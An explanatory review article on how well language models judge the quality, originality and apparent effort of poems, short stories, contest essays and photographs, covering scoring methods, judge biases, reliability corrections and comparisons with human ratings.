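# Can Language Models Judge Aesthetic Quality and Human Effort in Art and Writing?

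## What does it mean to judge a creative work well?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Many recent ones also accept pictures. People mostly use these models to produce writing, but the models can also evaluate it. If someone gives a model a short story and asks for a mark out of ten, it returns a mark, usually with a paragraph of reasons. A language model used this way is a *model judge*. Researchers use model judges to grade stories, poems, essays and pictures that people would otherwise have to grade, and contest organisers have tried them on entries. AI developers use automatic scores to train other models. Some of these scores come from reward models, which learn from human preferences to output a number.

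Using language models as judges grew out of chatbot testing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, choose between pairs of chatbot answers. Its choices matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans matched one another. But of the eight kinds of question in their test set, only writing and roleplay are at all close to literature. A poem isn't right or wrong the way a maths answer is, so we first have to decide what the judge should assess.

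### Quality, originality, effort and popularity

A judge asked to "rate this story" might be rating its quality, meaning how well it succeeds as a story, or its originality. The judge might also be estimating *apparent effort*, which is how much labour the work seems to have taken, judging from the work alone. This can differ from the labour it did take. People tend to value a thing more when they believe it took a lot of work (the effort heuristic), so perceived effort also affects the other ratings. Or the judge might be predicting what other people will like, which requires no taste, since a bookseller can order the right number of copies of a novel she dislikes.

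Human raters judge the same work differently depending on which of these questions they are answering. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Teresa Amabile had experts rate collages on many attributes. *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (Baer and McKool, 2014) reports the correlations between these ratings, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together and 0 means that they have no such relation. Creativity ratings correlated strongly with ratings of novel use of materials (.81), moderately with aesthetic appeal (.43), and hardly at all with technical goodness (.13).

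*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) reuses 90 poems that Lamb and colleagues collected in 2015. Thirty came from the magazine *Poetry*, thirty from small magazines that pay five or ten dollars a poem, and thirty from an open forum for beginners, where none of them had received any positive feedback. Non-expert readers rated all 90. Their ratings of quality, skill and effort tended to fall as the venue's prestige rose (correlations of -.33, -.35 and -.45), and the beginners' poems tended to score highest. Only novelty clearly rose with prestige (.38).

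Those readers' quality ratings were misleading as a guide to what *Poetry* prints, but they can't be wrong in the same way as a sample of what ordinary readers enjoy. If a model judge preferred the forum poems, the same model would do badly when compared with the editors and well when compared with these readers. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) argues for a similar separation in the study of stories, preferring measures of individual narrative attributes to a single benchmark of "narrative quality".

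Originality looks like the easiest of these to automate, because a language model already computes how surprising a text is. The measure is *perplexity*. For a text of N words, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word in light of the words before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p_i ).

If a language model gives every word in a text a one-in-ten chance, the text's perplexity is 10. (Strictly, models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Less probable wording means higher perplexity, but not necessarily more creativity. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested perplexity as a measure of creativity on plot summaries, half by people and half by language models. The averages were 7.0 for the human plots and 7.4 for the machine ones, with a spread of about 4 in each group, so perplexity barely separated them. The labels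 are somewhat doubtful, since the paper counted every human plot as creative and every model plot as uncreative. But even with better labels, high perplexity wouldn't be enough to show creativity, because misprints are improbable too. Researchers usually define creativity as novelty plus acceptability, meaning that the new thing also has to suit its purpose, and perplexity doesn't distinguish a fresh metaphor from a garbled one. Perplexity may still affect how model judges behave, since *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour low-perplexity text.

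### Getting a verdict out of a model

The simplest method is to show the judge one work and ask for a number, say from 1 to 5. This takes one query per work. But nobody has defined what a 4 means, and Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

Pairwise comparison avoids this problem by showing the judge two works and asking which is better. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five stories to 4,005 for 90 poems. Ranking works in batches is a compromise. Sawicki and colleagues, for example, gave models fifteen poems at a time and asked them to put the poems in order.

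A rubric replaces the overall verdict with a set of narrower ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) adapted the Torrance tests, a 1960s set of psychological tests of creative thinking, into fourteen yes/no tests for short stories. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) reports that when creative-writing experts applied them to 48 stories, those written by 2023 models passed three to ten times less often than those written by humans. A yes/no answer is easier to argue about than a mark out of ten, but someone still has to decide that these fourteen things are what makes a story good and how much each should count.

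There is also a way to get finer scores out of the same question. Before a model outputs a digit, it computes a probability for every digit it might output. Suppose that for one story the model gives "3" a probability of 0.3, "4" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.1, and that for another story it gives "4" 0.6 and "5" 0.4. The most likely answer is 4 both times. Weighting each score by its probability,

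score = Σ p(s) × s,

gives 3.8 for the first story and 4.4 for the second. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) credits the idea to Liu and colleagues, whose 2023 method goes by the name G-Eval, and adds a workaround for when the probabilities are out of reach: ask the same question about a hundred times and take the mean. The gain, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the average keeps the model's uncertainty, which a single digit throws away. Researchers still score this way; *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the same weighted sum.

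### Routine hazards

Whatever the method, some errors turn up so regularly that any experiment with model judges has to deal with them.

The order in which a language model sees two answers can change which one it prefers. Zheng and colleagues used the same chatbot to produce two similar answers to each question, then showed them to a judge in both orders. Among the 2023 models they tested, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and the first version of Claude in 24%, mostly because it chose whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the two verdicts agree. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, reports that order bias has become negligible in five judge models from 2024 and 2025. That conclusion seems premature, because the test paired each answer with an exact copy of itself. The 2023 judges already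 called such pairs ties and went wrong on answers that were similar but not identical. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds order effects in judges that take images, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds, in six judges across four datasets, that even the order in which a rubric lists its score options shifts the result.

Length can also sway a model's judgment. Soumik included answers that a model had expanded to nearly three times their length without improving them, and measured each judge's length bias as the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +.40, GPT-4o near zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 -.12, a slight preference for shorter answers. No single correction for length would therefore work for every judge. Formatting mattered more for most of the judges. In a sample of pairs that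 presented the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

All of this comes from chat answers, where experimenters can add text they know is padding. They can't test fiction as cleanly, because a longer story may be better for being longer.

A good judge must also use the rating scale well, and models can be too lenient or too harsh. Sawicki and colleagues asked several models to sort the 90 poems, one at a time, into good, medium and bad. Thirty belonged in the bottom class based on their venue. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 put none there, and one from April 2024 put one. GPT-4o put 11 there and Claude 3 Opus put 20, so the leniency was already fading within that generation. In the plot experiment by Lu and colleagues, the judge gave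 human plots a higher average than machine plots (2.7 against 2.0 out of 5), but only 3 of the 150 human plots scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. The judge's scores were useful for comparing the two groups but useless for setting a cutoff for "good". The researchers also found that the judge rated the same item consistently across three runs only 40% of the time.

### Crowds, experts and the Consensual Assessment Technique

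Because a poem has no answer key, researchers check model judges against people. Crowd ratings come from general readers or viewers, and expert ratings come from experienced writers, artists or critics. For example, *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)* used ten expert raters for its stories: five with master's degrees in creative writing, three with doctorates in English, and two who had published their own work and assessed student writing. English teachers and graduate students counted as "quasi-experts". Publication venue, the measure used for the 90 poems, amounts to an expert rating by magazine editors, although they gave no formal ratings.

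The best-established way of pooling expert judgments is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Amabile introduced in 1982. It counts a product as creative to the extent that experts, rating independently, agree that it is (Amabile and Pillemer, 2012, *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*). In a typical study, participants all make the same kind of work, such as a story about a boy and a girl shown in a drawing. Experts in the field then rate each work for creativity independently, each in a different random order. They are given no definition of creativity and don't have to explain their ratings. They rate the works relative to one another, so a middling poem can earn a high mark in a weak batch. The researchers then check the panel's reliability, which estimates how closely a similar panel would reproduce the pooled ratings. The highest possible reliability is 1, and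 researchers treat .70 as the minimum acceptable value. Across 21 early studies, reliability ranged from .72 to .93, and the average panel had slightly more than ten judges.

Baer and McKool defend the technique by arguing that people already settle such questions this way at the highest level, as when Nobel committees ask experts rather than fill in checklists. This directly challenges any method like the fourteen yes/no tests. They grant that expert opinion changes over time, but argue that this hardly matters for everyday products, few of which are at the cutting edge. That seems right for students' stories, but it is much less reassuring for unconventional works, which deliberately depart from the usual form, style or subject of their genre. Later experts are most likely to overrule earlier ones on such works.

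It is also not clear how much expertise the judges need. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, review some studies in which expertise mattered a lot and others in which it made no visible difference. For instance, novices' judgments are closer to experts' on short stories than on poems. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024) deliberately extends the technique to non-experts because it studies how stories affect readers in general.

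### Measuring agreement, and its ceiling

Suppose human readers rank five stories 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a model ranks the same stories 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The model reverses the first two stories and the last two, but orders the other eight of the ten possible pairs as the humans do. Its *pairwise accuracy* is therefore 80%, which should be judged against the 50% that random guessing would get on average.

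*Rank correlation* puts the same information on a scale from -1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), with 0 for no relation. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, over the total: (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. As long as there are no ties,

accuracy = (1 + tau)/2,

so either number gives the other. Ties are common when scores run from 1 to 5, and then the formula no longer holds. The other usual measure, Spearman's rho, works from how many places each story has moved, and for these rankings it comes to 0.8. A rho of 0.8 in one paper and a tau of 0.6 in another can thus describe exactly the same performance. Neither measure registers harshness. Cseh and Jeffries mention a study of film ratings in which critics and novices correlated very highly although the critics gave much lower marks.

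Even a perfect judge would score less than 1, because the human ratings are themselves noisy. The same review describes a study in which ten poets and 106 college students rated the creativity of some 200 poems. The students appeared more reliable as a group, at .94 against the poets' .83, but only because there were so many of them. With ten raters in each group, the students' reliability fell to .53. The Spearman-Brown formula, which relates a panel's reliability to its size, implies that two individual poets would correlate at only about .33, and two individual students at about .10. Pooling the ratings averages out much of that disagreement, but no judge, human or machine, could predict the noise that remains.

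The usual correction divides it out:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the human scores).

Suppose a model correlates at .50 with the average of the ten poets' ratings. Dividing by .91, the square root of that average's reliability (.83), gives a corrected correlation of .55. For ten students, whose average has a reliability of .53, the divisor is .73 and the same .50 becomes .69. These square roots are also ceilings, since a judge that reproduced the poets' underlying consensus exactly would still be expected to correlate at only .91 with their average rating. Pairwise tests have a ceiling too. When Lu and colleagues had graduate students pick the more creative of two examples, the students matched the labels 73% of the time, so if a model matched 75% on that material, the remaining 25% should not all be counted as errors.

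The correction removes only random disagreement. If all ten poets dislike rhyme, their shared dislike counts as consensus, and a model that dislikes rhyme gets credit for it. The correction also becomes unstable as reliability falls. *Relationships among creativity indices* reports a reliability below .20 for five haiku experts. Dividing by the square root of a reliability that low would more than double any correlation. The researchers sensibly dropped the ratings.

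## How closely do model ratings of writing match human ones?

Across studies, agreement between model and human ratings of writing has ranged from none to a rank correlation of .87. The low figures come mostly from short stories and the high ones from poems and essays. But the studies also differ in which models were used, whose ratings counted as correct and how many readings were averaged, so these results are not enough to conclude that models understand poems better than stories.

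### Short stories

The fourteen yes/no tests of creativity come from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), an early study with a very discouraging result. Eight people who write or teach fiction suggested 126 things to look for in a creative short story. The researchers reduced these to fourteen questions, which they named the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. A judge decides, for instance, whether the story avoids clichés, has an original form and has a subtext.

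The researchers tried the tests on 48 stories. Twelve had appeared in *The New Yorker*, by writers such as Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length to match each of the twelve, working from a one-sentence plot summary. Ten new experts, including creative-writing professors and literary agents, judged the stories without seeing the authors' names, with three experts per story. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, the GPT-3.5 stories about 9%, and the stories by the other two models about 30%.

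Agreement on yes/no questions needs a correction for luck, because when most stories fail, a judge who says no to everything will often be right. The usual measure is kappa,

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' kappa averaged .41 across the fourteen tests. They agreed better on how many tests a story passed in total, with a correlation of .69. The researchers then had the same three models apply the tests, with prompts that told them to list their evidence before answering. Measured against the majority verdict of the experts, each model's average kappa was close to zero. GPT-4 got above .2 on two of the fourteen tests, and the other models never did.

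This low agreement is worse than it sounds, because the stories were easy to tell apart. A judge that ignored the questions and answered yes for every *New Yorker* story and no for every other story would match an expert's verdicts about 79% of the time, given the pass rates above. Chance agreement would be 56%, so kappa would be about .5. The models missed a difference that was obvious to the experts, who liked the *New Yorker* story best in 89% of their comparisons. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so the result is evidence about that generation only.

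*Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024) found weak agreement between human ratings and those of language models, mostly small ones from the same period. The study used 1,056 short stories, some by people and most by older programs such as GPT-2. Three human raters had scored each story on six criteria, including coherence, surprise and engagement. The best model judge was Beluga, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Beluga was a poor guide to which of two stories was better, since its scores on single stories had an average Kendall's tau of .25 with the human averages. It could tell fairly well which programs wrote better stories. When the researchers averaged the scores of all the stories by each program and ranked the programs, Beluga's tau rose to .70, slightly below an individual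 human rater's .73.

The weak agreement is partly due to unreliable human ratings. The reliability of the raters' averaged scores ran from .28 for surprise to .56 for complexity, with a mean of about .40, which keeps the highest correlation any judge could reach far below 1. Beluga gave nearly the same scores when asked again, with reliabilities between .80 and .93, but this consistency is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy. Adding detailed scoring guidelines to the prompt didn't help, and it lowered agreement on single stories.

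A later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024), compared model judges with experts and a crowd. Sixty people and 60 models wrote stories of about five sentences around three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After the researchers removed stories that were too long or too short, 431 remained. Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, whom the paper counts as experts, rated all of them for creativity without knowing who wrote what. Three model judges, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, did the same. A crowd of 96 non-experts rated 273 of the stories, with five raters per story.

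The average creativity ratings, out of 5, were:

| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts put the human stories well ahead. The non-experts reversed that order, and the model judges reversed it by an even wider margin.

Ismayilzada and colleagues then looked for features of the text that predicted each group's ratings. The best predictor for the experts was how much a story differed in meaning from the other stories on the same cue words. Stories that differed more tended to get higher ratings from the experts and lower ratings from both the crowd and the models, whose ratings rose with the number of distinct words. The model stories were both wordier and more alike than the human ones, so these features partly indicate who wrote the story. Experts may reward unusual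 ideas while the others reward elaborate prose, but any judge who favoured human authors would also seem to favour unusual ideas in this analysis. Testing what predicted ratings among the human stories alone would be more informative.

Recognising machine writing doesn't by itself lead readers to give it a low mark. The experts, who marked the machine stories down, correctly identified the author as human or machine 94% of the time, but the non-experts were right 81% of the time and still preferred the machine stories. The small expert panel is a more serious worry, because two graduate students who agree with each other may share a taste that working novelists or editors don't.

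Model ratings have also matched human ones poorly on other fiction. Lu and colleagues report a correlation of only .159 between human reviewers' creativity scores and a model judge's. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) finds weak agreement even on stories written entirely by people, with a tau of .01 for surprise.

### Poems

Sawicki and colleagues got much better agreement from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two models from the first half of 2024. They used the 90 poems that ordinary readers had ranked almost backwards, and set the correct order by ranking the poems by the prestige of the venues that published them.

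The models judged the poems in several ways. In one version, they saw a single poem, wrote out their reasons and assigned it to one of the three venue classes. In another, Claude 3 Opus ranked all 90 poems by quality in one go, ten times over, with the poems in a new order each time. GPT-4o couldn't do this reliably, completing only 3 of 20 attempts. In the last version, each prompt held fifteen poems, five from each class, which the model scored from 1 to 5 and listed from best to worst. The researchers made 100 of these sets, so each poem came up about seventeen times, and they averaged its positions. The rank correlations with venue were:

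| Method | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One poem at a time | .57 | .62 |
| All 90 together | .57 | – |
| Fifteen at a time | .87 | .82 |

With a correlation of .87, Claude 3 Opus picked out the forum poems almost without error but only partly separated the two kinds of magazine. If the top poem in a list of fifteen gets 15 points and the last gets 1, a perfect sort would give the three classes averages of 13, 8 and 3. Claude 3 Opus's averages were 11.65 for *Poetry*, 9.06 for the small magazines and 3.33 for the forum, so the gap between the two kinds of magazine was about half what a perfect sort would give.

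The correlation is still high because of how the sample is built. A judge that ranked all thirty forum poems last and the other sixty at random would score .75 on average, so most of the .87 comes from spotting the beginners' poems. That ability would be useful to an editor with a large pile of submissions, but the correlation is much weaker evidence that the model could choose between two publishable poems.

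The .87 may also be too high because the models were apparently given the poets' names. The ranking prompt asks the model to list each poem by author and title, and models may well have learned from their training data who publishes in *Poetry*. The Consensual Assessment Technique keeps authors anonymous to prevent this problem. The names can't explain the whole result, since the 90-poem prompt had the same format and yielded only .57, but it would be easy to rerun the experiment without them.

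Sawicki and colleagues also had the models rate poems for innovativeness, defined as being unlike other poems the model had seen, and for similarity, defined as the opposite. Poems from *Poetry* should therefore have scored high on one and low on the other, but both models rated them highest on both. Claude 3 Opus gave them 10.83 points for innovativeness and 11.22 for similarity. The models' scores on different criteria therefore seem to reflect a single overall rating of each poem. The short-story experiment had similar results. The model judges' ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated with one another at .92 to .99, compared with .83 to .89 for the experts and .64 to .74 for the non-experts. If this is right, a model's separate ratings for originality and craft mostly repeat the same overall rating.

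### Contest essays

Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten* runs a yearly contest in which readers send in long review essays and other readers rate them. The 2025 contest, for reviews of anything except books, drew 141 entries, according to Scene Wiki's *Non-Book Review Contest*. On 5 June 2026 the blogger Philosophy bear suggested in *What if self-promotion didn't matter anymore?* that someone test whether a model could predict the readers' ratings, and ran the test within days. The idea was that model judges could find good writers who have no audience. Cost matters in such a search, and the test cost about 50 cents per essay, while an expert reading in *Art or Artifice?* cost $20 and took half an hour.

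*I've Solved Content Discovery!*, by Philosophy bear, describes a method in which a model read two essays at once and scored each from 0 to 10, with 5 standing for a typical contest entry. An earlier version only asked which essay was better, but the model too strongly favoured whichever came first, and a simple choice lost information. Each essay was paired with ten different others, appearing first in five pairs and second in five. Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's regular models, judged every pair, and then Claude Opus, a much larger model, judged the same pairs. Each model ranked the essays by average score, and the final ranking averaged the two rankings.

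The sample contained 57 essays, all under 8,000 words: five finalists, two honourable mentions, thirty others from the top 50, and twenty picked at random from the rest. It included no prize winners, because they were too long or, in one case, withdrawn. For 27 essays, the blogger knew only a range of possible ranks, such as 1 to 5 for the finalists. The analysis therefore estimated the correlation that best fitted both the known ranks and the ranges.

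The estimated correlation was .76. With 57 essays, an ordinary 95% interval around it runs from about .62 to .85, and the missing ranks should widen it somewhat. Four of the five finalists were also in the models' top five, which would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries. The models ranked the other finalist, an essay about phase I clinical trials, 19th. The blogger guesses that this is because Alexander, a doctor, has many readers who are especially interested in medicine. Finalist status may also depend on more than reader ratings. In the 2024 contest, Astral Codex Ten warned that the list of finalists could differ from the ratings because of adjustments for the number of votes and the host's own judgement.

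Philosophy bear also gives a figure of .80, corrected for noise in the readers' ratings. Working backwards from it gives the reliability that the correction implies:

√reliability = .76 / .80 = .95, and reliability = .95² ≈ .90.

The stated assumptions are an average of 32 readers per essay and a reliability of .5, taken from studies of similar tasks such as grant review. These don't lead to .90. If .5 is the reliability of the averaged rating, the corrected correlation is .76/.71 = 1.07, which is impossible. If it is the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 32 readers a reliability of

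(32 × .5) / (1 + 31 × .5) = .97,

and the corrected correlation is only .77. To arrive at .80 with 32 readers, one reader's reliability would have to be about .22.

That lower value is quite plausible. The blogger suspects that .5 is too high, and in the poetry studies above the value for a single reader was .33 for poets and .10 for students. The corrected figure would be .78 with .33 and .86 with .10. So .80 is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the assumptions offered for it, and .76 is the number to rely on.

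The test has other weaknesses, and Philosophy bear acknowledges most of them. One blogger ran it without a preregistered plan, and decided to average Haiku's and Opus's scores after each model had produced good results alone. Averaging raised the correlation a great deal. It is a sensible way to combine two judges and could have been planned in advance, but a researcher who tries several ways of combining scores and reports the best will tend to get a correlation that shrinks on new essays. The blogger rejected a more complex weighting for this reason.

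The blogger also found a serious error just before publication. After jokingly asking Opus to defend its low score for one essay, the blogger discovered that the file contained four essays stuck together. Fourteen files were wrong, including some that were cut short. The blogger repaired them, reran their matches, added two eligible essays and dropped two more that turned out to be faulty. Any bad files still in the sample would probably lower the correlation, since a model can't judge an essay properly when it sees only half of it. A disagreement between model and readers prompted the check, and errors that happened to improve the agreement would have drawn no attention. This is a small concern, because the check then covered all the files.

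Contamination is harder to dismiss, because the contest was over before the test began and a model that had read about it might remember who did well. Philosophy bear thinks this unlikely, partly because automated tools couldn't access the entries. But Astral Codex Ten's *Vote In The 2025 Non-Book Review Contest* (2025) publicly named the finalists on 3 October 2025, eight months before the test. If the training data included that post, it casts the most doubt on the most impressive result, the four finalists in the top five. However, the models placed the clinical-trials essay 19th even though it was on the same list. They also couldn't have sorted the other 52 essays just by remembering the finalists.

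Repeating the test on a contest still in progress would settle the matter, because no model could have seen the scores. Philosophy bear promised to do this with the 2026 contest, which Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* (2025) had announced would be about books again. No result seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Works | Human standard | Agreement |
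|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 48 stories, 36 by models | Three experts | Kappa near 0 |
| Chhun and colleagues | 1,056 stories, most by older programs | Three raters | Tau .25 for stories, .70 for programs |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | 431 very short stories, about half by models | Two experts; a crowd | Same preference as the crowd, opposite to the experts |
| Sawicki and colleagues | 90 poems by people | Publication venue | Rank correlation .57 to .87 |
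| Philosophy bear | 57 contest essays | Blog readers | Rank correlation .76 |

**The age of the model** matters. Sawicki and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the same 90 poems, one at a time, with the same prompt. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 reached .34, the April 2024 version reached .57, and GPT-4o, from May 2024, reached .62. After a gain that large in six months, the zeros from 2023 are a poor guide to current models. But agreement on human-written stories was still weak in 2026. Larger models don't always do better, either. Haiku predicted the contest readers' judgments slightly better than Opus did, and Beluga did better than the ChatGPT of its time. Differences between developers may matter as much. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closer to two human raters than GPT-4o did.

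Evidence is mixed for the popular explanation that models have the taste of a crowd rather than of experts. The five-sentence stories support it strongly, since the same model ratings agree with the crowd's and contradict the experts'. The poems are equally strong evidence against it, because the crowd preferred those from the forum while the models preferred those from *Poetry*.

A bias toward machine-written text may help explain why these findings differ. All 90 poems were by people, but about half of the five-sentence stories were by models. A judge that favors machine prose will disagree with experts on such a sample even if it ranks the human stories sensibly. The same bias could also have lowered agreement with experts in *Art or Artifice?*, where three-quarters of the stories came from models. It can't explain everything, because agreement was also weak on the 2026 stories, which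 were all by people. Still, anyone using a model judge on human submissions should give more weight to tests on human writing.

Telling the model whose taste counts also helps. In another run on the contest essays, Philosophy bear asked Opus to write a short assessment of each essay's likely reception, then predict how the blog's readers would vote. Its predictions correlated with the votes at .82, higher than the quality ratings from Opus alone or the two-model average. The gain over Opus's quality ratings could be luck (p = .1), and writing the assessments may have contributed. But some of what looks like bad judgement may come from asking models about quality instead of what these readers like. The blogger suspects that this version predicts votes better but judges merit worse. I think that is probably premature, because nobody has measured merit separately here.

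**The range of quality in the sample** has a large effect that is easy to overlook. It's harder to rank ten good essays than to rank five good ones and five terrible ones. If a judge correlates at r with human ratings, and we then move to a sample where true quality varies only u times as much, the new correlation is roughly

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If r = .80 and the spread is halved, this gives a correlation of .55, even though the judge hasn't changed. The wide range of quality among the poems raised their correlation, as the calculation with the shuffled magazines shows. The contest essays probably had a narrower range, since people who enter such a contest write better than most bloggers, which makes .76 more impressive. But *Art or Artifice?* had the widest range of all, from *New Yorker* fiction to GPT-3.5, and its judges still failed to match the human ratings, so a wide range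 isn't enough to produce a high correlation.

The evidence for **comparing works rather than scoring them singly** is weaker than it looks. Sawicki and colleagues credit comparison for the rise from .57 to .87, because a model that has to rank poems can't call them all decent. But Claude 3 Opus scored .57 both when it ranked all 90 poems at once and when it rated them one at a time. Comparison seems to help only when the set is small enough for the model to handle. Some of the gap may also come from other differences, since the fifteen-poem version averaged more readings of each poem than the others, and the single-poem version allowed only three possible answers, which makes any ranking coarser. When Chhun and colleagues showed the judge a human story for reference, agreement on single stories fell. Philosophy bear paired the essays but didn't run a version that scored them alone, so we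 can't tell how much the pairing contributed to the .76.

Much of the agreement in the encouraging results comes from averaging. Beluga went from .25 to .70 just by moving from single stories to averages over many. The contest test compared twenty model scores per essay with the average of perhaps 32 readers, while *Art or Artifice?* compared one yes or no from a model with the majority of three experts. Asking the same model again removes only its random error, and Philosophy bear estimates that fifty matches per essay instead of ten would add about .01. Adding a second model helped much more, presumably because Haiku and Opus make different mistakes. Opus, for example, favored formal experiments more. More human readers also help, but they do so by making the human average less noisy, not by improving the model's judgment.

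Agreement also varies by **genre** and is worst for fiction. This may be because an essay states its argument on the page, while a story can depend on what the author leaves out, and subtext is one of the things the fourteen tests measure. But the fiction studies also used more machine text, older models in several cases, and often fewer readings per verdict. None of these experiments gave the same model stories, poems and essays under the same conditions, so the poor results on fiction may come from how the experiments were designed.

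## How well do models judge pictures?

Recent models agree fairly well with people about which photographs and generated images are good. Results for drawings and paintings vary much more, and are best for models trained on experts' scores of similar works. A model can reach the same verdict as people for different reasons, so even good overall agreement doesn't show that it judges pictures as people do.

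### General models and trained judges

The simplest picture judge is a general model, such as GPT or Gemini, that accepts images as well as text. Part of the model converts the image into a form that the rest can process like words, so a user can show it a painting and ask for a mark out of ten. The alternative is a *trained judge*, a model trained on pictures with known human scores to predict the scores of new ones. Many learned from AVA, a 2012 collection of about 255,000 photographs scored by non-experts. Reward models for images, such as PickScore, learn instead from people's choices between two generated images.

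In *ArtiMuse*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge pictures and write critiques of them. They collected 10,000 images, including 4,111 photographs, 3,095 paintings, drawings or works of calligraphy, and 1,453 pictures from image generators. Experts with three to more than thirty years' experience commented on eight attributes of each image, such as composition, technical execution, originality and emotional effect, and gave it an overall score.

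In the first stage of training, a general model with 8 billion parameters learned to comment on the eight attributes. This took more examples than the experts could supply, so the researchers added about 360,000 images from older collections. They gave a language model the scores or remarks people had left for each image and had it write the comments. Much of what ArtiMuse learned to write is therefore a language model's explanation of a human score. In the second stage, the model learned to output scores from 0 to 100 using a two-letter code for each one, from "aa" for 0 and "ab" for 1 up to "ey" for 100. The final score is an average weighted by each code's probability, as in G-Eval.

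These are the rank correlations with human scores on four collections. The first three contain only photographs.

| Judge | AVA | PARA | FLICKR-AES | ArtiMuse's own images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtiMuse, trained on the collection tested | .827 | .936 | .814 | .614 |
| ArtiMuse, trained on AVA only | .827 | .697 | .647 | .395 |
| GPT-4o | .509 | .697 | .605 | .333 |
| InternVL3-8B (ArtiMuse before training) | .364 | .667 | .553 | .187 |

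Training helps, but much of the gain disappears when the pictures and the raters change. After training on AVA alone, ArtiMuse did no better on PARA than GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, and only slightly better on the last two collections. A model seems to learn the preferences of a particular group of raters as well as anything more general about pictures. The letter codes mattered much less than the training data, since the correlation on AVA only fell from .827 to .820 when the model wrote its score as an ordinary number.

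### What people and models say about a photograph

Photographers who ask for feedback usually want to know what to change, which a score can't tell them. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) compared written critiques instead. They took 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for comments, and kept the three highest-voted critiques of each photo. GPT-5.5 and eight open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 7 to 397 billion parameters then critiqued the same photos.

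The researchers used eight versions of the prompt, which varied the length of the critique, whether the model should write as an experienced photographer, whether the prompt listed aspects to consider, and whether the model wrote one critique or three at a time. In the main version, the model wrote 50 to 150 words as an experienced photographer, and the prompt didn't list aspects to consider.

For 100 of the posts, GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 compared critiques by six of the models with human ones. Each judge saw the photo, the post and two unlabelled critiques, and chose the one that would be more useful to the photographer. In the main version, all four judges preferred the critiques by the frontier (most capable) models to the human critiques. They chose the model's critique in between 52% of pairs, when Claude Opus 5 judged Qwen3.5-397B, and 99%, when GPT-5.5 judged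 its own critiques. Length explains part of this preference. The human critiques averaged 54 words, and when the models had to write 30 to 60 words, every judge chose the models' critiques less often. Claude Opus 5 then chose Qwen3.5-397B's critiques in only 42% of pairs, although all four judges still preferred the two strongest models' critiques to the human ones.

The judges disagreed sharply about the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3-8B's critiques to the human ones in 81% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 preferred them in 9% of the same pairs. GPT-4o was the outlier, agreeing with Claude Opus 5 on 52% of all 600 pairs, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 agreed on 86%. Many open-weight models learned partly from GPT-4o's output, so GPT-4o may have been favoring its own style. The study's two human annotators rated how similar the critiques were, not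 how useful, so we don't know which judge was closest to what photographers would want.

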